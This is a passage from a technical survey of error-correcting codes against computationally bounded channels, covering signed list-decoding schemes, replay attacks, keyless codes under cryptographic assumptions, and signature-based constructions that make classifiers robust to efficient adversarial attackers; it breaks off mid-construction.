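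For large alphabets, Micali and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes with a list decoder by Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan that handles error rates up to 1 − √R. For example, at R = 1/16, a codeword of 1,600 symbols carries 100 symbols of message, counter and signature. The classical limit is (1 − 1/16)/2 = 15/32, or 750 errors. The new limit is 1 − √(1/16) = 3/4, or 1,200 errors.

The receiver can recover from this many errors because the sender's codeword only has to be close enough to the received word to appear on the decoder's list. The channel can encode a message of its own and copy 1,200 symbols of the result over the sender's codeword. The received word is then much closer to the channel's codeword than to the sender's, so a decoder that looked for the nearest codeword would return the channel's message. The list decoder finds both messages, and the receiver rejects the channel's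 because it has no valid signature.

The table compares the limits at several rates. The last column applies to a different family of codes.

| Rate R | Classical unique decoding, (1 − R)/2 | Signed Reed–Solomon codes, 1 − √R | Signed folded Reed–Solomon codes, 1 − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1/4 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

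The advantage of signed Reed–Solomon codes over classical decoding is largest at low rates and very small at high rates. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) uses a rate R below 1/4 for a classification task in which the attacker may change (1 − √R)n positions.

Guruswami and Atri Rudra introduced folded Reed–Solomon codes, which bundle several neighbouring symbols of a Reed–Solomon codeword into one larger symbol. These codes have efficient list decoders for error rates arbitrarily close to 1 − R. Peikert already used them in 2006. *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2010), the journal version of the scheme, raises the limit for large alphabets from 1 − √R to 1 − R. At R = 1/16, the channel may corrupt almost 15/16 of the codeword.

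No code of rate R can correct more than a 1 − R fraction of errors. Peikert argues informally, by counting, that a message of Rn symbols can't be recovered if fewer than Rn symbols of the codeword survive. The journal version points out that a bounded channel can also simulate random noise, for which Shannon's theory sets the same limit.

Getting close to the limit takes a lot of computation. When the error rate is ε below 1 − R, Guruswami and Rudra's decoder runs in time polynomial in n, with an exponent that grows in proportion to 1/ε², according to *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback*. Any better list decoder would improve the scheme without a new proof. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026) deals with the same limit for ordinary Reed–Solomon codes.

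Peikert suggests running a fast ordinary decoder first, which saves the receiver most of the work when there are few errors. In the example with 1,600 symbols, any two codewords differ in at least 1,501 places. If the fast decoder finds a codeword within 300 places of the received word, every other codeword is more than 1,200 places away. The channel can't have made that many changes, so the receiver can accept the nearby codeword without list decoding or even checking the signature. If there are more errors, the receiver runs the list decoder and checks the candidates in order of decreasing counter value, stopping at the first valid signature.

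### The replay attack

The scheme requires the sender to keep a counter and a secret key, and it is secure only against bounded channels. Micali and colleagues prove in three propositions that these requirements are hard to avoid at error rates above 1/4 for bits and above 1/2 for large alphabets. Peikert gives the threshold for an alphabet of q symbols as ½(1 − 1/q), which is 3/8 for four symbols.

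The first proposition concerns codes in which neither the sender nor the receiver keeps any state, meaning that neither remembers anything from one message to the next. They may use random bits and even share a secret key. An efficient channel can still defeat the code by replaying an old codeword:

1. The channel picks two random messages, m and m′. It has the sender encode m, keeps a copy of the codeword x, and delivers x unchanged.
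2. It has the sender encode m′, which gives the codeword x′.
3. If x and x′ differ in fewer than half of their bits, the channel delivers a word midway between them. This takes at most about n/4 changes to x′.

The receiver should output m′. But if the channel had picked the two messages in the opposite order, the same midpoint would have been just as likely, and the correct output would have been m. Without memory of what came before, the receiver can't tell these cases apart, so it is wrong at least half the time.

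The attack requires two codewords that are close enough together. By the Plotkin bound, any 2n + 1 binary codewords include at least one such pair. There are n(2n + 1) pairs, so a random pair is close with probability at least 1/(n(2n + 1)), and the receiver is then wrong at least half the time. The channel therefore causes an error with probability at least 1/(2n(2n + 1)), which is about one in four million for n = 1,000. This is small but not negligible, and the channel can repeat the attack on new messages. Over a large alphabet, the attack works on any pair, because two codewords differ in at most n places and n/2 changes always reach a midpoint. The receiver is therefore wrong at least half the time.

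Signatures don't prevent this attack, because the old message is genuine and its signature is valid. The counter prevents it by giving the later message a higher value, so the order of the two messages can be determined.

The same attack limits classifiers. In the robustness game of Garg and colleagues, the attacker may draw further examples from the distribution. Suppose the two labels are equally common. The attacker gets an input x, draws examples until it finds an x′ with the other label, and submits a word midway between them, choosing at random between two midpoints as the channel does. If the budget covers half the distance, a classifier that has to choose one of the labels is wrong half the time, even if every genuine input contains a valid signature. A counter doesn't help, because test inputs are drawn independently and have no order that would make one of them current. The classifier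 can still avoid these errors by raising the flag ⋆, which is not penalized on a tampered input.

### Public senders and unbounded channels

In the second proposition, the channel knows all the sender's inputs, including any keys and the current counter value. The sender and receiver may both keep state, and the receiver may have secrets of its own. The channel has the sender encode one random message, then encodes 2n other messages itself. It uses the same counter value for each, so the counter doesn't protect against the attack. Among the 2n + 1 codewords, at least two are close together, and the sender's codeword belongs to such a pair with probability at least 2/(2n + 1). If it does, the channel delivers the pair's midpoint, and the receiver is wrong at least half the time. For large alphabets, the channel has to encode only one extra message.

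Silbak and Wichs use codes with no secret key, so a channel can replace half of the codeword with part of a fresh encoding of another message. They therefore accept an upper limit of 1/2 on the error rate.

In the third proposition, the channel has unlimited computing time, and the receiver keeps no state and has only public inputs. Such a channel could attack the signature scheme by forging a signature with a high counter value. The proposition covers every scheme with such a receiver, so its proof needs a more general attack. The channel has the sender encode up to 2n + 1 different messages. For each codeword, it searches all words within about n/4 changes for one that the receiver would decode incorrectly at least half the time. If it finds one, it delivers that word and stops. Otherwise, it delivers the codeword unchanged and goes on to the next message.

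The search must eventually succeed. By the Plotkin bound, two of the codewords have a midpoint that the channel can reach from either. If the search around the earlier codeword found nothing, the receiver decodes that midpoint to the earlier message at least half the time. That decoding is wrong when the later message was sent, so the search around the later codeword succeeds. For n = 1,000, the channel may have to examine more than 10^240 words for each codeword, so no efficient channel can carry out this attack.

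Peikert concludes from these results that the scheme makes the best possible use of the limit on the channel's computation. This conclusion is fair for the high error rates that the propositions cover. The propositions do not apply below the thresholds, where later codes beat the classical limits without a counter or a secret key.

### What the key and counter require in practice

The scheme assumes that the receiver gets the verification key without errors. Work on two-way communication shows why this assumption matters. *Optimal Error Rates for Interactive Coding II* (Ghaffari and Haeupler, 2013) considers two parties who converse over a noisy channel and start without each other's keys. List decoding leaves each party with several possible versions of the conversation, one real and the others produced by the channel. Signatures can identify the real one, but only once each party has the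 other's verification key.

The parties therefore send their keys along with the conversation, protected by an ordinary error-correcting code. A party can recover the key only if fewer than half of the symbols it receives are wrong. The channel can put all its errors in the symbols sent to one party, so if both speak equally often in a fixed order, the overall error rate has to stay below 1/4. Ghaffari and Haeupler also reach this limit against unbounded channels without signatures. In their setting, cryptography simplifies the construction but doesn't allow more errors.

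The counter causes different problems. Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*, point out that the scheme is secure only if the channel corrupts each codeword before it sees the next one. On a hard disk, for example, an attacker can read a newer codeword and mix part of it into an older one. Both messages appear on the list with valid signatures, and the receiver picks the newer one instead of the correct, older one. A channel that delays messages can do the same. The counter also makes it harder to run one sender on several servers, because the servers would have to coordinate on every message to avoid reusing a value.

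## Codes that need no secret key

Micali and colleagues use a secret key and a counter to stop the channel from exploiting codewords it has made or seen. The sender needs both only at error rates above 1/4 for bits, or 1/2 for large alphabets. Since 2020, researchers have built codes in which the sender keeps no secret key and remembers nothing between messages, and the channel knows everything the receiver knows. Over large alphabets, these codes correct up to twice as many errors as classical ones. Unlike the codes of Guruswami and Smith, they don't require the receiver to have more computing power than the channel.

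### Close codewords that are hard to find

At low error rates, the midpoint attack works only on two codewords that are unusually close together. Classical codes prevent it by keeping all codewords far apart. Grossman and colleagues allow close pairs but make them hard to find.

Every high-rate code has some codewords that are close together. If the sender encodes 600 message symbols as 1,000, some two codewords must differ in at most 401 places, by the pigeonhole argument behind the Singleton bound. An unbounded channel can find such a pair and defeat the code with 201 errors. An efficient channel may not be able to find one, as long as its designer couldn't find one in advance. The code therefore depends on a public seed, a random string that the sender, receiver and channel all know. Grossman and colleagues say that a code has pseudodistance d if no efficient algorithm, given the seed,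 can find two messages whose codewords differ in fewer than d places, except with negligible probability.

A large pseudodistance isn't enough for error correction. Suppose the encoder scrambles n-bit messages into n-bit codewords in a way that looks random. Two codewords that anyone can find will differ in about n/2 places, but every n-bit string is a codeword, so the receiver can't correct even one error. The construction therefore starts from a code that already has an efficient list decoder:

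1. The sender computes a short hash h(m) of the message m. A hash function maps long strings to short ones.
2. The sender applies a random-looking permutation π to the combined string (m, h(m)). The seed describes both h and π, and anyone can compute π in either direction.
3. The sender encodes the result with the list-decodable code.
4. The receiver runs the list decoder, undoes π on each candidate, and discards those whose hash doesn't match their message. Of the rest, it outputs the one whose codeword is nearest to the received word.

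The hash is much shorter than the message, so it hardly affects the rate. Each message has a single hash value, so the channel cannot freely choose what the sender encodes. For any two messages, only a tiny fraction of the possible hash values would put their codewords close together. If h were a truly random function with 128-bit outputs, a channel that tried 2^40 messages, about a trillion, would find a close pair with probability roughly 2^80/2^128, or one in 280 trillion.

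Suppose that an efficient channel makes at most pn changes and the receiver outputs the wrong message. The right message is also on the list, so both codewords are within pn places of the received word and within 2pn places of each other. Running the channel and then the decoder therefore produces a close pair, which is impossible if the pseudodistance is above 2pn. The decoder runs in a fixed polynomial time, so this argument covers channels that run much longer than the receiver.

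Over large alphabets, a code of rate R corrects errors at any rate below both 1 − R and 1/2. For R ≥ 1/2, this is twice the classical limit. The sender keeps no counter, so several servers can send without coordinating, and decoding still works even if the channel sees later codewords before it corrupts an earlier one.

The proof requires a hash function for which nobody can find two messages that, together with their hash values, satisfy a certain rare relation. Grossman and colleagues prove this property only for a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns truly random values and that everyone can evaluate but nobody can inspect. A real hash function is a program whose code is available to the channel. Silbak and Wichs report that nobody knows how to construct such a function from standard assumptions, so the security of the code with a real hash function is plausible but unproven.

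### Fresh randomness and fixed randomness

For large alphabets, Silbak and Wichs replaced the idealised hash function with standard ones. Their receiver doesn't need to know the seed beforehand either. They define two kinds of code, which differ in when the channel learns the sender's random string r.

- In a randomized code, the channel first chooses a message. The sender then draws a fresh r and encodes the message with it. The channel sees the codeword and chooses the errors.
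- In a self-seeded code, the sender draws r once and uses it for every message. The channel knows r before it chooses the message and the errors.

The self-seeded kind is stronger because it must work even when the channel looks for a message that is easy to corrupt under the particular r. It is also convenient. In Silbak and Wichs's example, software manufacturers each pick their own r for their encoders, and everyone else's decoders still work without any coordination.

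The two kinds of code need different hash functions. A hash function shortens its input, so some messages must share a hash value. Such a pair of messages is called a collision. The function h_r is collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm can find a collision when given r. Randomized codes need only a weaker property, which is that no efficient algorithm that must choose a message m before it is given r can then find a second message with the same hash. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Nobody knows how to get collision resistance from one-way functions alone, but it follows from almost every concrete assumption in cryptography, such as the hardness of factoring.

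### A hash in every symbol

The simplest version of the code only detects errors. The sender cuts the message into n pieces and sends n large symbols, each containing one piece, the string r and the hash h_r(m). The receiver joins the pieces, checks that all copies of r and the hash agree, and checks that the hash matches the message. If even one symbol arrives unchanged, it contains the true r and the true hash, so the channel can get a different message accepted only by finding a collision. The code can therefore detect changes to as many as n − 1 of the n symbols.

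These symbols must grow with the message because each holds a whole hash and a much larger piece of the message. To avoid this, Silbak and Wichs encode r and the hash with a control code, an ordinary code of very low rate in which any two codewords differ in almost every position. Each transmitted symbol then contains one piece of the message and one small symbol of the control codeword. For any ε > 0, this gives a code of rate 1 − ε that detects a 1 − ε fraction of errors over an alphabet of fixed size. By the Singleton bound, a classical code of that rate detects at most an ε fraction of errors.

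To correct errors as well, the sender encodes the message too:

1. The sender encodes m with a list-decodable code of rate about 1 − p, which gives n data symbols.
2. It computes h_r(m) and encodes r and the hash with the control code, which gives n control symbols.
3. It sends n pairs, each made up of one data symbol and one control symbol.
4. The receiver separates the pairs, decodes the control part to get r and the hash, and list decodes the data part.
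5. It outputs the candidate message whose hash under r matches.

The pairing in step 3 keeps the channel from concentrating its errors on one of the two codewords, as it could if the sender sent them separately. A channel that changes a fraction p of the symbols damages at most a fraction p of each codeword. The control code has a minimum distance of nearly n, so the receiver can decode it uniquely from almost n/2 errors, which is enough for any p below 1/2.

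The control code's low rate reduces the overall rate only slightly because its symbols are small. If each data symbol has 99 times as many bits as a control symbol, the control part takes up 1% of the transmission.

For example, suppose the codeword has 1,000 symbols and the channel changes 400 of them, so p = 0.4. The data code can have a rate of almost 0.6 and still be list-decodable from 400 errors. If control codewords differ in at least 990 places, the receiver can recover r and the hash from up to 494 errors. The correct message is on the list, and a wrong one could pass the check only if the channel had found a collision. The sender therefore transmits nearly 600 message symbols. A classical code that corrects the same number of errors has a rate of at most 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it carries at most 200 message symbols.

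An extra check lets the same decoder detect more errors than it can correct. The receiver encodes the recovered r and hash again and raises an error if the result differs from the received control part in more than pn places. In the example, a false pair of r and hash passes this check only if its control codeword is within 400 places of the received one. The false codeword is at least 990 places from the true one, so the channel must have changed at least 590 places. The decoder therefore corrects up to 400 errors and, when there are fewer than 590, outputs a wrong message only if the channel finds a collision. At p = 0.1, the rate is about 0.9 and the code detects almost 90% of errors.

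These figures are nearly the best possible, because the error rate has to stay below 1/2 without a secret key, and no code can have a rate above 1 − p.

The alphabet has a fixed but very large size. In their proof, Silbak and Wichs use data symbols of at least (4/ε)^5 bits to get within ε of the optimal rate. For ε = 0.04, that is 10^10 bits, more than a gigabyte per symbol. Smaller symbols would probably work, but the guarantee is in terms of the number of damaged symbols, whatever their size. A channel that flips one bit in every symbol therefore destroys the codeword while changing only a tiny fraction of the bits. This makes the code suitable for long bursts of errors, but scattered bit errors need a different construction.

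### Why beating the Singleton bound requires cryptography

Silbak and Wichs also prove that their assumptions are necessary, by showing that any self-seeded code that beats the Singleton bound contains a collision-resistant hash function. This function can be located in the code with 1,000 symbols, for example.

The hash of a message m is the first 200 symbols of the codeword produced by encoding m with the string r. A message contains nearly 600 symbols of information, so the hash is shorter than its input. If an efficient algorithm could find two messages with the same hash, their codewords would agree in the first 200 places and differ in at most 800, so a word halfway between them would be within 400 changes of both. The decoder can output only one message for that word, so it would be wrong if the sender had sent the other. But the code corrects 400 errors against every efficient channel,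 so no such algorithm exists.

For a general error rate p, the hash keeps a 1 − 2p fraction of the codeword. It shortens the message when R > 1 − 2p, which is exactly when the code beats the Singleton bound for unique decoding. For error detection, the hash keeps a 1 − p fraction, since the channel has to turn one codeword completely into the other. The proof also covers codes whose receiver knows the seed, such as those of Grossman and colleagues, so giving the receiver the seed doesn't weaken the required assumption.

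For randomized codes, the proof supposes that one-way functions don't exist. By a theorem of Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, an efficient algorithm could then take the output of any efficient function and sample an almost uniformly random input that produces it. The channel keeps the first 200 symbols of the codeword and uses this algorithm to sample a message m′ and a random string r′ that would give the same 200 symbols. Those symbols don't determine the message, so m′ differs from the true message at least half the time. The channel then delivers a random midpoint between the two codewords. The sender was almost equally likely to have sent either one, so the receiver often picks the wrong message, and the code fails.

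This converse is consistent with the codes of Guruswami and Smith, which need no unproved assumption, because those codes only withstand channels with less computing power than the one in the proof. That channel has to run the encoder and other polynomial-time algorithms.

The result is also weaker for binary codes than for codes over large alphabets. No binary code can correct a fraction p of errors at a rate above Shannon's capacity, 1 − H(p), which is below the Singleton bound, 1 − 2p, whenever 0 < p < 1/2. At p = 0.11, for example, the capacity is 0.50 and the Singleton bound is 0.78. The proof shows that binary codes need cryptography to detect errors beyond the Singleton bound, but it leaves open whether they need it to correct errors at rates above the classical binary limits.

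### Binary codes with a public seed

Pairing symbols doesn't work for bits, because a single bit has no room for a second part. Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, return to a public seed that the receiver also knows, and distinguish two levels of security. A code is selectively secure if it withstands channels that choose the message before seeing the seed, and adaptively secure if it withstands channels that may see the seed first. Selective security is enough if the sender fixes the message, such as the text of a book, before drawing the seed. It doesn't cover an attacker who reads the seed and then influences what people send.

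The selectively secure codes rely on learning with errors (LWE), the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve large systems of linear equations modulo a number when each equation is slightly wrong. The codeword is

c = mB + h(m)G,

where B and G are fixed matrices of bits and the arithmetic is modulo 2. In the version that only detects errors, B and G together form an invertible square matrix. The receiver inverts it, gets a message and a hash, and checks that they match.

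For a false message m′ to pass, its codeword must be close to that of m. Silbak and Wichs choose G so that the strings yG, for all possible hash values y, form a code that can be list-decoded at error rates close to 1/2. Anyone who knows m, m′ and h(m) can therefore compute a short list that must contain h(m′). The code is secure if the channel can't find an m′ whose hash is on the list computed this way.

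Earlier work had used LWE to build hash functions that avoid such lists, but only if the list doesn't depend on the hash function. Here it does, through h(m). Silbak and Wichs solve this by using many pairs of these functions. A short ordinary hash of the message determines which function from each pair to use, and h(m) consists of all the results. Unless their ordinary hashes collide, m and m′ use different functions in at least one pair. The function that m′ uses there wasn't used to compute h(m), so the earlier guarantee applies to it.

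The result is a binary code of rate close to 1 that detects error rates close to 1/2. Against an unbounded channel, a code that detects errors at that rate must have a rate close to zero. To correct errors, the sender adds redundancy so that the whole code is list-decodable at error rate p. Two candidates on the list may then differ in up to 2pn places. G can handle this as long as 2p is below 1/2, so the code works for every p below 1/4.

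Its rate is the Blokh–Zyablov bound, the best rate that efficient list decoders achieve for binary codes. Near p = 1/4, this is about 0.04, while the capacity is 0.19 and the limit for unbounded channels is zero. The gain is less clear at lower error rates. At p = 0.11, the rate is about 0.23, less than half the capacity and slightly below the 0.24 that the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees even against unbounded channels. However, no efficient decoder is known for codes at the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, so in the middle of the range of error rates, the main benefit of limiting the channel's computation is efficient decoding.

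For adaptive security, Silbak and Wichs propose a new hash function. It writes the message in base 3, multiplies it by a random matrix modulo 3, rewrites the result in binary and multiplies that by a random matrix modulo 2. Linear algebra easily breaks either multiplication alone, but switching between the two moduli seems to prevent this. They conjecture that no efficient algorithm finds collisions with a probability exponentially better than guessing. They know of no earlier study of this function, so the conjecture has much less support than LWE. The hash function gives the same detection result as before, but it gives correction at the Blokh–Zyablov rate only while p is below a quarter of that rate, so up to about 0.08. The binary codes of Grossman and colleagues reach about 0.10, with an idealised hash function.

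*Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) removed both limitations. Its codes are adaptively secure, correct every error rate below 1/4 at the rate of the best known list-decodable codes, and detect error rates close to 1/2 at a rate close to 1. The paper builds the hash function from trapdoor hashing, which exists under any one of four standard assumptions: LWE and the number-theoretic assumptions decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH), quadratic residuosity (QR) and decisional composite residuosity (DCR).

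### Reaching Shannon capacity

The remaining weakness of these binary codes is their rate. In *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) aim for capacity, 1 − H(p), for every p below 1/4. They build on pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like random strings to anyone without the key. They reach capacity in three settings, but their argument is heuristic in the setting with only a public seed.

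In the first setting, the sender and receiver share a secret key. Lipton's scrambling already achieved capacity here, but each part of the key could safely be used for only one message. The new codes stay secure when the key is reused, even if the channel can request encodings of messages it chooses and see how the receiver decodes words it chooses.

In the second, the receiver has a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to send. This reverses the roles in Micali and colleagues' scheme, where the sender has the secret key. These codes achieve capacity with unique decoding for p below 1/4 and with list decoding for p below 1/2. They require pseudorandom codes and a stronger form of one of the four standard assumptions, in which the problem is hard even for algorithms that run somewhat longer than polynomial time. If the channel can also observe the receiver's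 decoding, the proof needs a random oracle.

The third setting has only a public seed. Lu and colleagues take a secret-key code and publish its encoder and decoder as obfuscated programs. Anyone can run these programs, but nobody can extract the key from them. They prove security assuming ideal obfuscation, an idealisation much like the random oracle. No binary code with only a public seed provably reaches capacity against every polynomial-time channel under standard assumptions.

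### Why 1/4 and 1/2 are still the limits

All the uniquely decodable codes in this section correct errors only up to a rate of 1/4 for bits and 1/2 for large alphabets. Above these limits, the replay attack of Micali and colleagues works on almost any pair of codewords, so the channel doesn't have to search for a close pair and no hash function can prevent the attack.

Below the threshold, the channel has to search for two codewords that are close together. With 10,000 bits and p = 0.11, they must differ in at most 2,200 places, while a random pair differs in about 5,000. Close pairs may exist, but the hash makes them hard to find.

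The table compares the codes by setup, assumption and the error rates p at which they work. "BZ" stands for the Blokh–Zyablov bound. "Limited" channels have less computing power or memory than the code requires, and "polynomial" means any polynomial-time channel. Decoding is unique unless otherwise noted.

| Code | Setup | Channel | Assumption | Error rates | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Gopalan and Lipton | shared secret key, synchronized | polynomial | one-way functions | bits: below 1/2 | 1 − H(p) |
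| Micali and colleagues | sender's signing key and counter | polynomial | one-way functions | bits: below 1/2; large alphabets: below 1 | bits: that of the list-decodable code; large alphabets: 1 − p |
| Guruswami and Smith | public random draw | limited | none | bits: below 1/2, list decoding | 1 − H(p) |
| Shaltiel and Silbak, 2016 | none | limited | hard problems for circuits | bits: below 1/2, list decoding | 1 − H(p) |
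| Shaltiel and Silbak, 2020 | none | limited memory | none | bits: below 1/4 | 1 − H(p) |
| Shaltiel and Silbak, 2022 | public random draw | limited | none | bits: below 1/4 | 1 − H(p) |
| Shaltiel and Silbak, 2023 | none | limited | hard problems for nondeterministic circuits | bits: below 1/4 | 1 − H(p) |
| Grossman and colleagues | public seed | polynomial | idealised hash function | large alphabets: below 1/2; bits: up to about 0.10 | large alphabets: 1 − p; bits: BZ |
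| Silbak and Wichs, randomized | none | polynomial | one-way functions | large alphabets: below 1/2 | 1 − p |
| Silbak and Wichs, self-seeded | none; sender picks a public string | polynomial | collision-resistant hashing | large alphabets: below 1/2 | 1 − p |
| Silbak and Wichs, selective | public seed, drawn after the message | polynomial | LWE | bits: below 1/4 | BZ |
| Silbak and Wichs, adaptive | public seed | polynomial | new conjecture on mixed arithmetic | bits: up to about 0.08 | BZ |
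| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | public seed | polynomial | LWE, DDH, QR or DCR | bits: below 1/4 | BZ |
| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | shared secret key, reusable | polynomial | pseudorandom codes | bits: below 1/4 | 1 − H(p) |
| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | receiver's secret key, public key for senders | polynomial | pseudorandom codes and a stronger form of LWE, DDH, QR or DCR | bits: below 1/4, or below 1/2 with list decoding | 1 − H(p) |
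| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | public seed | polynomial | ideal obfuscation (heuristic) | bits: below 1/4 | 1 − H(p) |

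## A signature that protects a vulnerable classifier

In the codes of Micali and colleagues, a signature lets the receiver reject false messages. Garg and colleagues use signatures to protect the classifier h in any task where h has a small ordinary risk α but makes many more mistakes when an attacker may flip a few bits of the input. They leave h unchanged and attach extra data to each input, so that efficient attackers can no longer exploit those mistakes, though unbounded attackers still can.

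### One key for all inputs

In the first attempt, whoever generates the examples holds a secret signing key and attaches to each input x a short signature σ of x. The new classifier checks σ with the public verification key. It outputs h(x) if σ is a valid signature of x, and the flag ⋆ otherwise.

If h classifies x correctly, an attacker who changes only σ cannot get a wrong label, because the classifier outputs either h(x) or the flag. To get one, the attacker has to change x to some x′ that h misclassifies and supply a valid signature for x′, which no efficient attacker can do. An unbounded attacker can try every possible signature until one is valid, and since σ is short, overwriting it uses little of the perturbation budget.

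This attempt has two faults. First, the classifier needs the verification key, but in the standard definition of a learning problem the learner receives only examples. If the learner could receive other information, that information could include a robust classifier, which would make the task trivial. Second, only the holder of the signing key can generate examples, so nobody else can sample from the distribution.

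### A key for every input

Garg and colleagues remove both faults by generating a new pair of keys for every input and attaching the verification key to the input. The learner then needs only examples, which anyone can produce. Each signing key signs only one input, so a one-time signature scheme, which is secure only for a single signature per key, is enough. Because sampling is public, the claim of robustness is also testable if the learner is efficient. Anyone who says they have a successful attack can prove it by winning the robustness game more often than the claim allows.

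But now the attacker can replace the key. It generates its own key pair, changes x to x′, signs x′ with the new signing key, and writes the new verification key and signature over the originals. If the verification key and the signature have 256 bits each and 20 flips make h misclassify x, this takes at most 20 + 256 + 256 = 532 changes and very little computation.

An error-correcting code prevents this. The full task, which is Construction 7 in the preprint, generates each example as follows:

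1. Draw an input x with label y from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh signing key and verification key vk.
3. Sign x, which gives a signature σ of ℓ bits.
4. Encode vk as an n-bit codeword [vk], using a code that corrects up to er·n errors, where er is a constant.
5. Output the input (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y.

The classifier decodes the last part to recover vk and checks σ against x. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and ⋆ if not.

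Theorem 8 in the preprint shows that efficient attackers with a budget of er·n win with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, so they do essentially no better than an attacker who changes nothing. It also shows that unbounded attackers with a budget of b + ℓ win at least as often as they would against the original classifier h with a budget of b.

The second part follows from the exhaustive search for a signature. For the first part, suppose an efficient attacker makes at most er·n changes. The decoder then recovers the original key vk, wherever the changes are. The classifier outputs a label only if the signature is valid for x′ under that key. Either x′ = x, and the label is wrong with probability at most α, or the attacker has produced a valid signature on a new input. A forger could use such an attacker much as it uses a channel in the proof for Micali and colleagues' codes.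 It draws an example, requests one signature on x, runs the attacker and returns the new input with its signature. This reduction assumes that the forger can answer the attacker's queries, so it must be able to compute h and sample from the original distribution efficiently.

The signature has to be short, but long enough that an attacker is unlikely to guess it. A length of c log₂ n bits is too short, because an attacker can guess the signature with probability n^(−c), which is not negligible. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length is a power of log n, which exist if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. With ordinary one-way functions, the signature can have length n^δ for any small δ > 0, which is still far below er·n for large n.

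### An example with a 784-bit image

Suppose x is a black-and-white image of 784 bits, the signature has 256 bits, and the encoded key has 10,000 bits and corrects 1,000 errors. The key then makes up 91% of the 11,040-bit input, and the image 7%. Flipping 20 bits fools the original classifier h.

An unbounded attacker can flip those 20 bits and overwrite the signature with at most 276 changes, or 2.5% of the input. An efficient attacker fails even with 1,000 changes. It could overwrite the whole image and still have 216 changes left, but it has no valid signature for the new image, so the classifier outputs ⋆.

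An attacker with a large enough budget can defeat the scheme without forging a signature. The attacker generates its own keys, and its encoded key typically differs from the original in about 5,000 of the 10,000 positions. The decoder returns the false key if the key part is within 1,000 positions of the attacker's codeword, so about 4,000 changes to the key part are enough.

| Attack | Number of changes | Who can do it | Output |
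|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 20 image bits, keep the signature | 20 | anyone | ⋆ |
| Overwrite the whole image, keep the signature | up to 784 | anyone | ⋆ |
| Flip 20 image bits and forge a signature | up to 276 | unbounded attackers | wrong label |
| Flip 20 image bits, sign with a new key and replace the old key | typically about 4,150 | anyone | wrong label |

Anyone can turn any image into a valid signed input, so the signatures here, unlike most, don't show who made an input. An efficient attacker fails because a signed input with a different image and a key the attacker controls is too far from the original input. Almost all of that distance comes from the error-correcting code.

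The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't strictly cover inputs of one fixed size. Garg and colleagues point out that when n is small, an attacker whose running time is a very large polynomial is hardly different from an unbounded one. The example would need a concrete assumption, such as that an attacker running for fewer than 2^100 steps has at most a tiny probability of forging a 256-bit signature.

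### Detection rather than correction

An error-correcting code protects the key but not the image. If the image has been changed, the classifier recovers the key, uses it to detect the change, and refuses to answer. In coding terms this is error detection, since the classifier never recovers the original image or its label.

Detection is a much weaker guarantee than correction if the classifier's answer is needed. An attacker who can flip only one pixel can make the classifier reject the input, and this doesn't count as a win in the robustness game. Random noise also causes rejections, even when it wouldn't have misled h. If 1% of all bits flip at random, the image and signature both arrive intact only about three times in 100,000, so the classifier rejects nearly every input.

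Since the classifier may flag any tampered input, even the key doesn't need error correction. Any two codewords of a code that corrects 1,000 errors differ in at least 2,001 positions. If a stricter classifier output ⋆ whenever the key part was not exactly a codeword, an attacker would need at least 2,001 changes to replace the key. The guarantee would then cover 2,000 changes instead of 1,000, because such a code can detect twice as many errors as it can correct. The decoder makes the classifier tolerate accidental damage to the key. A single random flip lands in the key part nine times out of ten, and the classifier in Construction 7 still gives a label when it does.

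Without a limit on computation, settling for detection might not help much. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites Florian Tramèr's result that, disregarding computing time, detecting small perturbations is as hard as classifying them correctly. Construction 7 avoids this limitation because its detector only has to work against efficient attackers.

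The extra data also has to be redundant. Before they helped develop Construction 7, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody showed that limiting the attacker's computation doesn't help when every position of the input is independent of the others, because a polynomial-time attacker can still find misclassified inputs by changing a vanishing fraction of the positions. That result doesn't apply to Construction 7, because its signature depends on the image and the key, and the bits of the encoded key depend on one another.

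### From one classifier to a whole task

Theorem 8 compares two kinds of attacker on one classifier. It leaves open whether some other classifier for the same task would also withstand unbounded attackers. People can usually still recognise an image after a small change, so a robust image classifier exists in principle.

Garg and colleagues therefore ask whether an efficient learner could find one. Earlier work, by Bubeck and colleagues and by Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, had constructed tasks for which no polynomial-time learner produces a robust classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. Applying Construction 7 to such a task gives a new task with two properties:

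- Whatever classifier a polynomial-time learner produces, an unbounded attacker defeats it with probability close to 1, using a budget that is a vanishing fraction of the input.
- There is a classifier that efficient attackers can't defeat beyond its ordinary risk α, even if they may change a constant fraction of the input.

The first property holds because anyone can attach keys and signatures. A learner for the original task could attach them to its examples, run a robust learner for the new task, and then attach them to every input it classifies. This would give a robust classifier for the original task, which no efficient learner can produce.

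This result is stronger than Theorem 8 because it applies to every efficient learner, not just one badly chosen classifier. It still relies on the flag and on a base task built from cryptography.

### A classifier that must always answer

A program that reads traffic signs can't refuse to answer just because a sign looks suspicious. For such cases, Garg and colleagues give another task, Construction 13 in the preprint, whose classifier always outputs 0 or 1. Here the label depends on whether the signature is valid:

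1. Draw a string x and a label y, where 0 and 1 are equally likely.
2. Generate fresh keys, and encode both x and the verification key as n-bit codewords [x] and [vk].
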